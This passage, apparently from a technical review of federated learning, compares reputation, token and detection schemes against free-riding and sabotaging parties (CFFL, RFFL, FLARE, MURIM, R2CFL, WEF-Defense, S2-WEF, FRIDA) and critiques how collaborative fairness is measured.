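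Both CFFL and RFFL keep the scores on a server. RFFL's server doesn't reveal them to the parties, so an honest party that is removed can't check the calculation. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead have peers keep track of one another's reputations.

### Earning trust and spending it

A party can train honestly until its reputation is good and then stop. Under RFFL this gains it only a little extra time, because every party starts with a full share. In the example with random values, a free-rider that cheats from the start lasts until round five. One that first doubled its share through honest work would last seven rounds after it stopped.

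A free-rider does better if it trains occasionally. Suppose 11 parties always have a cosine of 0.6, and a twelfth trains every second round and sends random values in the others. Its share swings between 0.037 and 0.050 and never falls to the threshold of 0.028, so it stays in the group while doing half the work. Training only one round in three isn't enough to stay in, but a party that knows how to replay wouldn't have to train at all.

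The detector from Chen's team, which also relies on past rounds, shows how mixed the effect of memory can be. Nakamura ran it on the current round alone as well, against the same parties that stopped training after two honest rounds. These are some of the F1 scores, all for evenly divided data:

| Dataset and fake update | With all past rounds | Current round only |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, replay with noise | 0.198 | 0.927 |
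| MNIST, plain replay | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-10, plain replay | 0.554 | 0.698 |
| CIFAR-100, random values | 0.986 | 0.000 |

In the first row, the detector caught most of the free-riders without its memory. With memory, many of the attacks on MNIST went undetected through all 50 rounds of training. In the last row, the detector caught almost every free-rider with memory and none without it. It failed against plain replay on MNIST in both cases, so memory can't have been the only weakness there.

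Nakamura rates both CFFL and RFFL as unable to detect parties that switch, but did not run either method. For RFFL, this rating seems too harsh when the party switches to random values and about right when it switches to replays.

### Slow to earn, quick to lose

Several recent designs try to stop a party from relying on its past record by making trust harder to gain than to lose. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), every party starts with a reputation of 1, which affects how often the server selects it. If a round makes the shared model noticeably worse, the server multiplies the reputation of everyone who took part by a penalty factor. After a good round, it multiplies their reputations by a number slightly above 1, up to a maximum reputation of 1.

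With a penalty of 0.5 and a recovery factor of 1.05, for example, a party needs 15 good rounds to recover from one bad round. Honest parties that share a round with an attacker receive the same penalty, though the researchers expect the loss to be temporary. A free-rider that returns the model unchanged never makes it worse, so it is unlikely to be penalized.

Three other designs include more in the reputation score. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) combines several measurements and adjusts the threshold during training. *MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) checks whether parties are truthful about their computing power and privacy settings. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) presents R2CFL, a system that bases reputation on whether a filter against sabotage accepts a party's updates.

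| Scheme | What the score measures | Dishonest parties in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| CFFL | Accuracy on a validation set | One free-rider sending random values |
| RFFL | Cosine with the combined update | Free-riders sending random values; saboteurs |
| FLARE | Consistency, distance from other updates, attendance | Saboteurs, including some that sent noise |
| MURIM | Response time and unusual contributions | Parties that misreport; saboteurs |
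| R2CFL | Acceptance by a filter | Saboteurs |

None of the three newer schemes was tested against a party that joins every round and sends plausible fake updates. FLARE's tests with noise come closest, since a crude free-rider would send similar noise.

### FLARE: several measurements and a moving threshold

FLARE's server calculates three scores for each party. The first compares the party's current update with its earlier ones, with a weight of 0.7 on the past. The second is 1 unless the update is unusually far from the average of all updates, in which case the score falls exponentially. The third depends on how often the party takes part and how steady its response times are. The server combines the three scores, giving more weight to whichever best separates trusted parties from suspicious ones at the time.

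It compares the result with a threshold that changes from round to round:

threshold = 0.5 + 0.4 × convergence − 0.5 × share of suspicious parties

If the convergence measure is 0.5 and 20% of parties look suspicious, the threshold is 0.6. A party that scores above 0.6 counts fully. One that scores 0.45 is under suspicion and gets a weight of 0.45/0.6, or 0.75. The server leaves out any party that scores below 0.3, but unlike in RFFL, an excluded party can come back. The threshold drops when many parties look suspicious, which avoids mass exclusions but might help a large group of cheats.

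After each round, a party's score rises by 0.05 if it behaved well and falls by 0.15 if it didn't, so a party must behave well 75% of the time to break even. Younesi and colleagues tested attackers that behaved well 70% of the time, just below that rate. From these changes alone, such an attacker loses an average of 0.01 per round, while one that behaved well 80% of the time would gain 0.01. But these changes may matter less than this suggests, because in the published algorithm the server also recalculates the score from the three measurements whenever a party takes part.

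The experiments used 100 parties, with ten taking part in each round. When 20% were malicious, the final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.6% if the attackers sent noise and 87.0% if they alternated between good and bad behaviour. It fell to 29.3% under an attack called ALIE, in which colluding attackers imitate the statistics of honest updates. Free-riders also try to look like honest parties, so the ALIE result is probably the most relevant to them, although ALIE attackers want to do damage.

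Two of the results are hard to explain. The team lists F1 scores as a measure of how well FLARE detects attackers, but the highest, 0.958, comes from a run with no attackers. Under ALIE, the F1 scores equal the accuracy figures for all three datasets, so they probably measure the trained model's performance instead. The team also switched off parts of FLARE one at a time, and accuracy fell even when they removed the noise that protects privacy, although removing noise should raise accuracy if it has any effect.

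Younesi's team use "free-riders" to mean parties that rarely take part, which the attendance score penalises. A free-rider in this report's sense could promptly send a replay in every round. It would get the full attendance score, stay close to the average update, and look consistent as long as the shared model kept moving in roughly the same direction.

### MURIM: checking what parties claim

MURIM uses a party's declared computing power to estimate how long it should take, and compares this with the time it actually takes. A match counts as 1, a near miss as 0.5 and anything else as 0. The server also calculates the party's contribution, based on the cosine between its update and the overall update, and checks whether it is an outlier, which might mean that the party added more noise than agreed. The server multiplies the results of the two checks and accumulates the evidence over rounds.

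The timing check could catch a party that skips training and replies in two seconds when its hardware should need 20, but the party can evade the check just by waiting 18 seconds before replying.

Madabushi and colleagues tested 100 parties, of which ten were lying about themselves. With evenly distributed data, the server removed all ten and no honest party, whatever the threshold. Uneven data forced a choice, most clearly on the census records:

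| Reliability threshold | Liars that remained, out of 10 | Honest parties removed, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 7.6 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 10.0 |

At the strictest setting, the server removed as many honest parties as liars on average. On uneven MNIST data, even a threshold of 0.10 removed an average of 3.8 honest parties, so the right setting depends on data that the server can't access.

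### Reputation from a filter

R2CFL's filter first averages each update with those of its nearest neighbours, gradually giving more weight to neighbours with good reputations. It then keeps the updates that lie closest together, 13 out of 20 in most of the tests. A party's measurement for the round depends on whether the filter kept its update and how far the update was from the rest. The server combines this measurement with the party's past reputation, which has a starting weight of 0.95.

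Reputation scores must take past decisions into account because the filter makes so many mistakes. If the filter must reject seven parties out of 20 and only six are malicious, it rejects at least one honest party every time. If nobody is attacking, all seven are honest. A moving average turns these decisions into something like an acceptance rate, so an occasional rejection does little harm.

This also helps explain the results when attackers waited. Bouchiha and Blanc had six of 20 parties start a backdoor attack in round 0, 30 or 60 of 100. Multi-Krum, a standard filter, rejected 7%, 18% and 26% of honest updates, respectively. They attribute the increase to attackers blending in before attacking. But a filter that always rejects seven parties, and catches all six attackers once they start, would reject about 7%, 16% and 24% of honest updates anyway. R2CFL's own filter rejected fewer,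 at 0%, 7% and 13%.

On clothing images with uneven data, honest parties ended with an average reputation of 0.82 and attackers with 0.10. These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers measured how often the filter accepts honest and malicious updates, then simulated the reputations by drawing acceptances at random with those probabilities. The simulation produced a gap of 0.21 between honest parties and attackers even with one filter that never flagged anyone, so part of every gap must come from the distance score.

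The random draws also spread the filter's mistakes evenly over the honest parties. If the data were uneven, the same hospital might be rejected in almost every round because its patients are unusual. Its reputation would then fall towards the attackers' level, while the average reputation of the honest parties still looked high.

Bouchiha and Blanc list free-riding among the threats, including parties that send old or low-effort updates, but they tested only poisoning and backdoors. A replayed update would probably do well under their rule because it lies near the average of the honest updates. Two free-riders that replay the same update are also at distance zero from each other, which makes them nearest neighbours.

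## What a low score costs: exclusion and weaker models

A scheme can respond to a low score by removing the party or by keeping it in the group but sending it less of what the others produce, and the founding schemes use both responses.

### Where the threshold falls

FPPDL's threshold is two-thirds of the average score on a rater's list, which is 1/(n − 1) in a group of n. A rater therefore reports party j if:

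match rate of j / sum of match rates < (2/3) × 1/(n − 1)

Multiplying both sides by the sum gives:

match rate of j < (2/3) × average match rate

The cut-off therefore depends on how often the parties on a list match the majority on average. If the average is 50%, a party that matches it 35% of the time is safe. If the average is 90%, the cut-off is 60% and the same party fails.

One removal can lead to another because it raises the average among the remaining parties. Suppose a rater in a group of five sees match rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.6, so the cut-off is 0.4 and only the party with 0.1 fails. After it is removed, the average rises to 0.77 and the cut-off to 0.51, so the party with 0.5 fails too. FPPDL repeats the check after every removal, so the second removal can follow immediately.

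One report is not enough to remove a party. The published algorithm requires reports from a majority of the parties, although the list of symbols in *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* mentions two-thirds. In a group of 15, a majority is 8 reports and two-thirds is 10. In a group of four, both rules require three, so every party except the accused must report it. The vote protects a party that only one or two others find useless, but it does little for the hospital with the rare disease, which is likely to score too low on most parties' lists for the same reason.

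The FPPDL researchers chose two-thirds after trying a range of thresholds on four honest parties. In some runs the parties had different sharing levels, and in others they had between 150 and 980 images each. Another run added a malicious party.

| Threshold, as a multiple of an equal share | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | The malicious party got in, and fairness fell |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Fairness and accuracy both stayed relatively high |
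| 1 | Collaboration ended within five rounds of joint training |
| 2 | Collaboration ended before joint training began |

The last two results follow from the arithmetic. If the threshold equals the average, every party below average fails, and there is always at least one unless all the scores are identical. Each removal raises the average for the remaining parties. If the threshold is twice an equal share, at most one party on each list can pass in a group of four.

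Two-thirds is thus the strictest threshold in the range that worked. The researchers could find that range because they knew which party was malicious. A real group would not know this and would have to use a threshold based on someone else's data.

### What removal does and doesn't take away

RFFL never readmits a party it has removed. FDPDDL reruns its opening stage whenever a new party joins or an existing one adds data, which might give a removed party another chance, but it's unclear from the published description whether that party may reapply. A permanent ban is reasonable for a free-rider that sent noise, but harsh on a hospital that scored badly because of a software fault it has since repaired. The other parties also lose that hospital's data for the rest of the training.

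*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), a critical review of the field, objects to how these schemes treat such mistakes. Researchers working on defenses against attackers often acknowledge that their methods will flag some innocent parties and include ways to correct this, whereas papers on collaborative fairness frequently present exclusion as just in itself. RFFL is a good example, since it offers no appeal.

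A removed party also keeps whatever it has already received. In FPPDL's experiments with 4 and 15 parties, most models converged within the first 20 of 100 rounds, so a free-rider caught in round 30 would miss 70 rounds of updates but lose very little accuracy. This is a good reason to test parties before training starts, as FPPDL and FDPDDL do.

### Paying for updates with tokens

FPPDL and FDPDDL make parties pay for what they download, at one token per update value. (FPPDL calls the tokens points.) Each party's initial stock is:

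tokens = sharing level × number of parameters × (n − 1)

With a sharing level of 0.1, a model of 100,000 parameters and four parties, each party starts with 0.1 × 100,000 × 3 = 30,000 tokens. That is enough to buy as many values as it is willing to send, which is 10,000 to each of the other three parties.

A party's initial stock of tokens depends on its sharing level, which is the number of artificial samples it releases divided by the number of records it says it has. The quality of the samples doesn't affect the stock. A hospital with 6,000 scans that releases 600 samples has a level of 0.1 and gets 30,000 tokens, while a clinic with 60 scans that releases 60 samples has a level of 1 and gets 300,000. A free-rider can get as many tokens as the clinic by claiming 60 records and releasing 60 images of random noise. The labelling test grades only the labels that parties return, so it won't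 penalise the free-rider for the images it released.

During training, party i divides its budget among the others according to their credibility, but can't buy more from any party than that party is willing to share:

values that i buys from j = min(credibility of j × budget of i, sharing level of j × number of parameters)

Suppose party i has 30,000 tokens and gives the other three parties credibilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It requests 15,000, 9,000 and 6,000 values from them, in proportion to their credibilities. If each seller's limit is 10,000, party i gets 10,000, 9,000 and 6,000, which leaves it 5,000 short. FDPDDL has a rule for filling that gap from parties with values to spare. Sellers send their largest values and replace the rest with zeros.

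The formula includes party i's ratings of the others but not their ratings of i, so a badly rated party can still spend everything it has. The penalty comes later, when the others buy less from it and its income falls.

How low a free-rider's credibility falls determines whether this drains its tokens completely, as Lyu and colleagues expected. In an example without the supplementary rule, four parties start with 30,000 tokens each and try to spend their whole balance every round. One is a free-rider whose updates have no effect. In FDPDDL's test, such a party gets about 0.32 of each rater's credibility, and its balance settles at about 29,000 tokens. Every round it buys about 29,000 values, all from honest parties, while each honest party buys 20,000 from other honest parties and nearly 10,000 useless ones from the free-rider.

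In this example, the tokens add little to what the credibility threshold does. A free-rider with a credibility of 1/6, the lowest it can have without being reported, still keeps a steady balance of about 17,000 tokens. It could run out only if its credibility fell close to zero, and by then most parties should already have voted to remove it.

### Download quotas

With a server, the penalty can be immediate. RFFL's server sets each party's quota directly from its reputation:

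quota = number of parameters × (party's reputation / highest reputation)

The server keeps that many of the largest values in the combined update, replaces the rest with zeros, subtracts the party's own weighted contribution and sends the result. The party adds this result and its own local update to its model, so the parties' models gradually diverge.

Sending the largest values first softens the penalty, because a party loses a smaller share of the total change than of the values. If ten values have sizes from 1 to 10, a party with a quota of half receives those of sizes 6 to 10, which make up 73% of the total change. In a group of otherwise equal parties, one just above RFFL's removal threshold still receives about the largest third of the values.

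CFFL multiplies the reputation ratio by a second ratio, the party's number of records divided by the largest number in the group. A party with half the highest reputation and half as many records as the largest party gets a quarter of the values. Its small dataset probably lowered its reputation too, so the party is penalized twice for the same weakness. A party that overstates its number of records gets a larger quota.

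When parties have different numbers of classes, CFFL uses the class count instead. If one party has images of only one digit and another has all ten, the first can receive at most 10% of the values. If its reputation is half the highest, it receives 5%. This party needs the others' updates most, since it can't learn the other nine digits from its own data.

Other designs weaken the model differently. *CoRe-Fed* (2026) briefly describes a 2024 method that assigns each party a submodel, a part of the full network, according to that party's contribution.

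### Fairness as a correlation

The founding papers evaluate these rewards by collaborative fairness, the principle that parties who contribute more should get better models. They measure it with the Pearson correlation, across parties, between contribution (usually the accuracy of a party's standalone model) and reward (the accuracy of its final model). The correlation is 1 if reward rises exactly linearly with contribution, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if reward falls exactly linearly.

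*A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* gives an example in which three parties contribute 1, 2 and 10. Rewards of 2, 3 and 4 rank the parties correctly, but their correlation with the contributions is 0.91 because the third party contributed five times as much as the second and receives only a third more. Rewards of 2, 4 and 20 are exactly proportional to the contributions, so the correlation is 1.

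FDPDDL's correlation fell as the group grew. These are the results for a convolutional network, the usual type for images, on handwritten digits that the researchers divided unequally among the parties. The accuracies are percentages for the best party:

| Parties | Fairness | FDPDDL | Standalone, as reported for FDPDDL | Standalone with unequal data, as reported for FPPDL | All data pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
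| 4 | 0.95 | 94.39 | 93.81 | 94.42 | 96.58 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 96.46 | 93.46 | 95.44 | 98.19 |
| 30 | 0.84 | 96.92 | 94.04 | 95.11 | 98.52 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 97.47 | 94.05 | 95.45 | 98.58 |

The table has two standalone columns because the FDPDDL paper gives only one set of standalone figures for all its experiments. The FPPDL paper labels the same figures as results for equal amounts of data and lists higher ones for unequal amounts. The higher figures seem the right comparison here, and against them the best party in a group of four gained nothing from FDPDDL. With a simpler network, it did slightly worse than alone, at 88.92% against 89.61%. The two papers may have divided the data differently, so gaps this small are weak evidence.

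Larger groups did gain, and so did parties whose own models were poor. On the hospital readmission records, the best of 50 parties reached 74.58% with FDPDDL, compared with 53.95% training alone and 76.21% with all the data pooled. Unlike the pooled training, FDPDDL also adds noise for privacy, so the graded rewards account for only part of the 1.63-point gap between them.

FPPDL, which encrypts its updates during training instead of adding noise, came closer to the accuracy of pooled training on the digits. As the group grew from four parties to 50, its best party's accuracy rose from 95.23% to 98.22%, but its fairness fell from 0.98 to 0.72.

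### A fair result in which everybody loses

A correlation doesn't change if every party's final accuracy drops by the same amount. Three parties with standalone accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% have a perfect correlation if they finish with 40%, 50% and 60%, although all three would have done better training alone.

Something close to this happened to CFFL. The RFFL researchers, both of whom had worked on CFFL, ran it again on handwritten digits with ten parties that had different numbers of classes:

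| Method | Average accuracy | Best party | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 53% | 92% | – |
| CFFL | 34% | 44% | 0.81 |
| RFFL | 73% | 94% | 0.998 |

CFFL lowered the parties' average accuracy by 19 points compared with training alone and halved the best party's accuracy, yet its fairness was 0.81. On small colour photographs, the parties averaged 22% accuracy with CFFL and 31% alone, and fairness was again 0.81.

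This contradicts *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, which reported that every party with uneven classes did better under CFFL than alone. The rerun used a different type of network, and CFFL may need different settings for it. CFFL was also the competing method in a paper that introduced RFFL. But in either case, a reader could not have detected the problem from a fairness score of 0.81.

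In the original CFFL results, even the most favoured party could end up with a weaker model than under ordinary federated averaging, which gives everyone the same model. With 20 parties and unequal amounts of digit data, the best party's accuracy was 93.25% under CFFL, 96.26% under federated averaging and 90.64% when it trained alone. On the census records with five parties, the best party gained only 0.03 points over training alone.

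### What the correlation can't measure

A high correlation between standalone and final accuracy doesn't show how often free-riders are detected. Suppose four honest parties have standalone accuracies of 90%, 88%, 86% and 84% and finish with 96%, 95.5%, 95% and 94.5%. A free-rider who can only guess among ten digits starts at 10% and finishes at 90%. The free-rider has gained 80 points and the best contributor only 6, yet the correlation is a nearly perfect 0.99 because the free-rider still comes last.

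The correlation can also be high when a scheme has no graded rewards. In a test from the RFFL paper with five parties and unequal amounts of digit data, ordinary averaging scored 0.95. When all the final models are nearly the same, tiny differences between them determine the correlation. The CFFL paper also tested an older method in which parties take turns exchanging a tenth of their update values with a server. On digits it scored 0.91 with five parties, −0.78 with ten and −0.82 with twenty. These scores are weak evidence of how well the method treated the parties, so they are a poor baseline for judging the founding schemes.

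Standalone accuracy is also a debatable proxy for contribution. The RFFL paper defends it as independent of the method being tested, which does allow comparisons between methods. But standalone accuracy ignores overlap between parties' data, and a party with specialized data may train a model alone that scores poorly on a general test set and still teach the others something no one else can. These problems are smallest when data is spread evenly across parties, and the FPPDL paper leaves measuring fairness on uneven data to future work.

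In the experiments with different sharing levels, both papers added each party's share of the total sharing level to its contribution. The sharing level also determines how many tokens a party starts with, so part of the correlation comes from the scheme's own rules.

### A theory of rewards that cost nothing to copy

The ordinary Shapley value divides a fixed sum. A model isn't a fixed sum, since the organiser can give everyone a full copy at no extra cost. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, worked out what a fair division could mean in that case. Write vᵢ for the value of the model party i could train alone, v(N) for the value of the model trained on everyone's data, and rᵢ for the value of the model that party i receives. Their main conditions are:

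- No reward is negative, and no reward is worth more than v(N).
- At least one party gets the full model, worth v(N).
- Individual rationality: each party gets at least what it could achieve alone, so rᵢ ≥ vᵢ.
- Fairness: as with the Shapley value, useless parties get nothing and equal contributors get equal rewards. A party that adds more to some group than another does, and never less, gets more. A party that improves its own data also gets more, unless it already has the best model available.
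- Stability (optional): no subgroup could leave and give every one of its members a better model.

They also want the total value of the rewards to be high, but this conflicts with fairness, because the total is highest when everyone gets the full model.

Their rule starts from each party's Shapley value φᵢ and the largest one in the group, φ*:

rᵢ = (φᵢ / φ*)^ρ × v(N)

At ρ = 1, rewards are proportional to Shapley values, and at ρ = 0 everyone gets the same model. Their example shows why pure proportionality can fail. Two parties have data worth 7 and 5 alone and 8 together, so their Shapley values are 5 and 3. The first party gets the full model, worth 8. The second gets (3/5) × 8 = 4.8, less than the 5 it could have had by staying out. Lowering ρ solves the problem:

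| ρ | First party's model | Second party's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 0.92 | 8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6.2 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 |

Unlike the best party in CFFL, the first party loses no accuracy at any setting, only its lead over the other parties. By this standard, CFFL's rerun failed the condition of individual rationality, which a correlation doesn't measure.

A lower ρ also gives better models to parties that contribute almost nothing. If a party's Shapley value is 1% of the largest, it gets a model worth 1% of v(N) at ρ = 1, 10% at ρ = 0.5 and 40% at ρ = 0.2. Only a party with a Shapley value of exactly zero gets nothing, and estimates from noisy accuracy tests will rarely be zero. In the earlier example, where replay gave a free-rider a Shapley value of 6.7 against 11.7 for each honest party, the free-rider would get a model worth 57% of the best one at ρ = 1 and 76% at ρ = 0.5.

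Sim and colleagues designed the rule for honest parties who hand their data to a trusted central party, which rules out most of the situations that FPPDL and FDPDDL address. They measure value by how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, so the parties don't have to agree on a validation set. To produce a weaker model, the central party adds random noise to the other parties' outputs, such as recorded house prices, until the model has the intended value. It adds no noise to the recipient's own data, so the recipient can't repair the model by training on them again.

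The experiments used regression tasks with three parties, plus one with ten. Models with a higher value usually predicted better, but on the diabetes and housing data, a party's predictions were worse than its standalone model's about 15% of the time. So a rule that guarantees a gain in theoretical value doesn't guarantee better predictions.

*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) relaxes the assumption that sources are honest and looks for fair rewards that also make it worthwhile for them to submit their true data. It still assumes that each source submits only one dataset and can't pose as several.

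### Counting ratios instead of differences

The conditions don't single out one rule. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, replace the amount a party adds with the proportion by which it improves the group:

relative contribution = v(group with i) / v(group without i) − 1

They average this over all orders of joining, count it as zero when the group without i has no value, and put the result into the same formula with ρ. They show that the resulting rule meets slightly weaker versions of the same fairness conditions, so choosing between the rules requires a further notion of fairness.

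They argue for ratios because doubling a weak model's accuracy from 10% to 20% may matter more than raising a strong one's from 90% to 92%. The original rule already favours the first improvement, which is 10 points against 2, so they are mistaken in saying that it rewards the second more. The ratio rule only widens the difference.

They also expect ratios to help weaker contributors, but the published formulas suggest the opposite. In the example with values of 7, 5 and 8, the first party improves the second's model by 60%, while the second improves the first's by 14%. At ρ = 1, the second party's reward is 1.9, down from 4.8 under the original rule, and ρ has to fall to about 0.33 before it benefits from joining. In the paper's comparison of seven parties, the weakest would get about 22% of the full value under the original rule and 13% under the ratio rule. Rewards fall because the ratio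 rule leaves out a party's value on its own, which the original rule counts when the party joins an empty group.

Two hospitals with identical data are worse off still, because neither improves the other's model and both score zero, as they do under leave-one-out. If the only other party is a free-rider, every score is zero and the formula can't be used, because it divides by the largest score.

### When withholding accuracy is justified

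The main argument for giving low scorers weaker models is that parties like the large banks may not join if smaller rivals get the same model. Suppose two banks have models that are 90% and 80% accurate. If the scheme guarantees the stronger bank 92% and limits the other to 86%, both gain and the stronger bank keeps a 6-point lead.

The RFFL researchers extend this to medicine. They argue that clinical trial data take a lot of time and money to collect, and that competing researchers won't supply good data if those who spent nothing get the same reward. Sim and colleagues add that rewarding contributors with models is more practical than giving them money, because hospitals mostly want better predictions and there may be no obvious source of funds to pay contributors.

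A simulation supports the claim about incentives, at least in a simplified setting. In *Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory* (2026), parties choose between cooperating and defecting. Cooperation is worthwhile early on, when joint training brings large gains in accuracy. As the model converges, the gains no longer outweigh the computing and communication required, and defectors gradually take over. The parties then share less, which lowers the final accuracy. With a reputation mechanism, cooperators take over instead. The result concerns only parties that respond to incentives, not honest ones that can't contribute more.

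*Fairness in Federated Learning* is mainly concerned with those honest parties. Almost a third of the papers that the review annotated are about collaborative fairness. The review considers it reasonable to reward companies of similar power according to their contributions, but points out that elsewhere, contribution depends on unequal access to resources. It also argues that excluding free-riders is a matter of security, and that calling it fairness hides whom the scheme is meant to protect.

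A small rural hospital may contribute little because it has few patients and no staff to label scans. If the scheme gives it a weaker diagnostic model, its patients get worse diagnoses, though they had no say in how much data it supplied. The large hospital gains from this only if the two compete. Withholding the better model is therefore much easier to defend among banks, or firms developing rival drugs, than among public hospitals. *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (2025) gives the example of institutions that train a shared model to read digitised historical documents. Such institutions have even less reason to keep a good model from one another.

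Weaker models also won't deter a free-rider that has no data, because even a poor model is better than none. Only exclusion can deter it, preferably before the first update arrives.

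## Checking whether a party trained at all

Contribution scores can't show whether a party trained, since a replayed update can score well and an honest clinic with only ten scans can score badly. Several detectors therefore ignore how useful an update is and check for by-products of training that are hard to fake. Cryptographic proofs verify the calculation itself.

### Counting which weights change

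Training changes some parameters, or weights, over and over and barely touches others, depending on the data. WEF-Defense (for "weight evolving frequency"), the 2022 detector from Chen and colleagues, uses this pattern. It looks only at the network's next-to-last layer. After each local pass over its data, a party measures how far every weight in that layer moved, and adds 1 to the count of each weight that moved more than average. Here is an example with four weights and three passes:

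| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in pass 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Change in pass 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Change in pass 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| **Final count** | **3** | **0** | **2** | **1** | |

A free-rider that replays an old update makes a single jump, so it has no training passes to count and must make up the counts. Nakamura assumes that it assigns the maximum count, 3, to every weight that moved more than average in the jump and 0 to the rest, which gives counts such as 3, 0, 0, 3. Real training also produces values in between.

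Each party sends its counts along with its update. The server compares them with the other parties' counts by distance, cosine and average size, and adds up how unusual the party is on each measure. It flags every party within 0.05 of the highest total. It then builds one model from the flagged parties' updates and another from everyone else's, and sends each group only its own model.

Chen's team tested this with ten parties and recorded the accuracy of the best model that a free-rider could obtain. These are the results, in percent, for one free-rider replaying updates when the data were even:

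| Dataset | Ordinary averaging | CFFL | RFFL | WEF-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98 | 78 | 88 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86 | 56 | 21 | 9 |
| Traffic signs | 95 | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| Census records | 79 | 79 | 73 | 61 |
| Bank marketing records | 85 | 76 | 72 | 64 |

Random guessing is 10% accurate on the first two datasets, the images of digits and objects, and 50% accurate on the last two. The free-rider's model therefore did no better than guessing on the first two datasets, but did better on the others. WEF-Defense identified replays in round three, and the free-rider probably kept what it had learned from the first models it received. Random values and added noise were detected in the first round. Detection took the same number of rounds whether free-riders made up 10% or 90% of the group. RFFL never detected a replay. Collecting and comparing the counts made training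 about 24% slower on average.

The flagging rule sets its threshold just below the highest score, so the party with that score always exceeds it, even if everyone is honest. The published detection results all come from groups with at least one free-rider, so they don't measure how often this happens. Each party also reports its own counts, and the server cannot confirm that they came from training.

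### Simulating the replay

WEF-Defense adds up the counts over all rounds, which is why it had trouble detecting parties that stopped training after a few honest rounds. Turning off this accumulation did not solve the problem of replays. With uneven census records and one free-rider in ten, the version without accumulation had an F1 score of 0 against replays.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that WEF-Defense catches every replay by round three. The invented counts may explain the difference. Chen's team noticed that replays produced a pattern similar to an honest party's but on a different scale. Nakamura's free-riders raise their counts to the maximum that real training could produce, which may remove the clue the older tests relied on.

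Nakamura's own detector, S2-WEF, exploits the free-rider's dependence on models that the server itself sent out. In each round, the server:

1. Takes its last two global models and works out the counts that a replay would produce.
2. Scores each party by the similarity between its counts and the simulated ones, dividing their cosine by the distance between them.
3. Calculates the older method's score for how unusual each party is, using the current round only.
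4. Tries to split the parties into two clusters based on both scores. If the clusters aren't clearly separate, it flags nobody.
5. Otherwise, takes the more unusual cluster and flags all its members if at least half of them exceed the threshold for either score.

Suppose the simulated counts are 3, 0, 0, 3. The honest party from the example reports 3, 0, 2, 1. Its counts have a cosine similarity of 0.76 to the simulated counts and a distance of 2.83 from them, so it scores 0.27. A free-rider that adds a little noise and reports 3, 0, 1, 3 scores 0.97. One that reports the simulated counts exactly has a distance of zero, so its score is enormous.

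The two scores detect different ways of faking training. On the census records, the older score missed every replay that the free-rider had divided into slices, while the new score detected 99.6% of them. When the free-rider instead added noise to the global model, the older score detected every case and the new score detected none.

The main tests used MNIST, the census records, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One party in ten switched to free-riding in round three, using one of five disguises. Testing each disguise on each dataset, with even and uneven data, made 40 combinations. The average F1 score was at least 0.90 in all but one, where the noise disguise on uneven census records scored 0.86. Most of that drop came from one of the five runs, in which an honest party's counts happened to resemble the simulated replay. Further tests on CIFAR-10 had between 5 and 50 parties, or up to 40% free-riders,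 and F1 scores stayed above 0.97.

S2-WEF's false alarms are more worrying. When nobody was free-riding, it flagged 8.8% of parties in an average round on the census records and 9.7% on CIFAR-10. With one free-rider on uneven CIFAR-10 data, the published precision implies a false-alarm rate of only about 0.4%. The difference probably comes from the rule S2-WEF inherited. If the suspicious cluster contains only the party with the highest score on the older measure, that party automatically crosses the threshold, and the vote confirms the accusation.

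A flagged party loses little under S2-WEF, because the server only leaves the party's update out of that round's average and still sends it the new model. If the server instead removed flagged parties permanently, and each honest party had an independent 8.8% chance of being flagged in every round, only about 1% of honest parties would remain after 50 rounds.

S2-WEF also requires most parties to be honest and all of them to use the same network. Nakamura acknowledges that a party could train honestly for a while, learn what real counts look like and then invent convincing ones. Choosing a different layer at random each time would make this harder, since the party would have to learn the patterns of many layers.

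### Looking for traces of data

Privacy research has shown that model updates leak information about the records used in training. *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) uses attacks that exploit this leak to check whether a party trained on any records at all. It proposes four tests, two for particular examples and two for the overall mix of labels.

For the first pair of tests, the server gives every party 100 labelled examples, called canaries, and tells it to train on them after training on its own data. The canaries change each round. The loss test measures how well each returned model fits them and flags parties whose loss is unusual. The cosine test compares a party's update with the gradients of the canaries and of 100 examples that no party received. If the update is no closer to the canary gradients than to the others, the party probably ignored the instruction.

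For the second pair of tests, the server estimates each party's mix of labels from its update to the last layer. The consistency test compares this estimate with the previous round's, since an honest party's data shouldn't change much. The diversity test checks whether a blend of the group's average mix and an equal mix can reproduce the party's estimate. Suppose the group's average is 50% cats, 30% dogs and 20% birds. A party with 45% cats, 31% dogs and 24% birds exactly matches a blend of 70% average mix and 30% equal mix, as one would expect from a replay with noise. A party with 10% cats, 80% dogs and 10% birds doesn't match any blend.

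The main experiments had eight parties. Each had 4,000 images, except for free-riders, who sent a rescaled replay with noise. The table shows F1 scores with one free-rider. The last row is a simple baseline that flags updates of unusual size.

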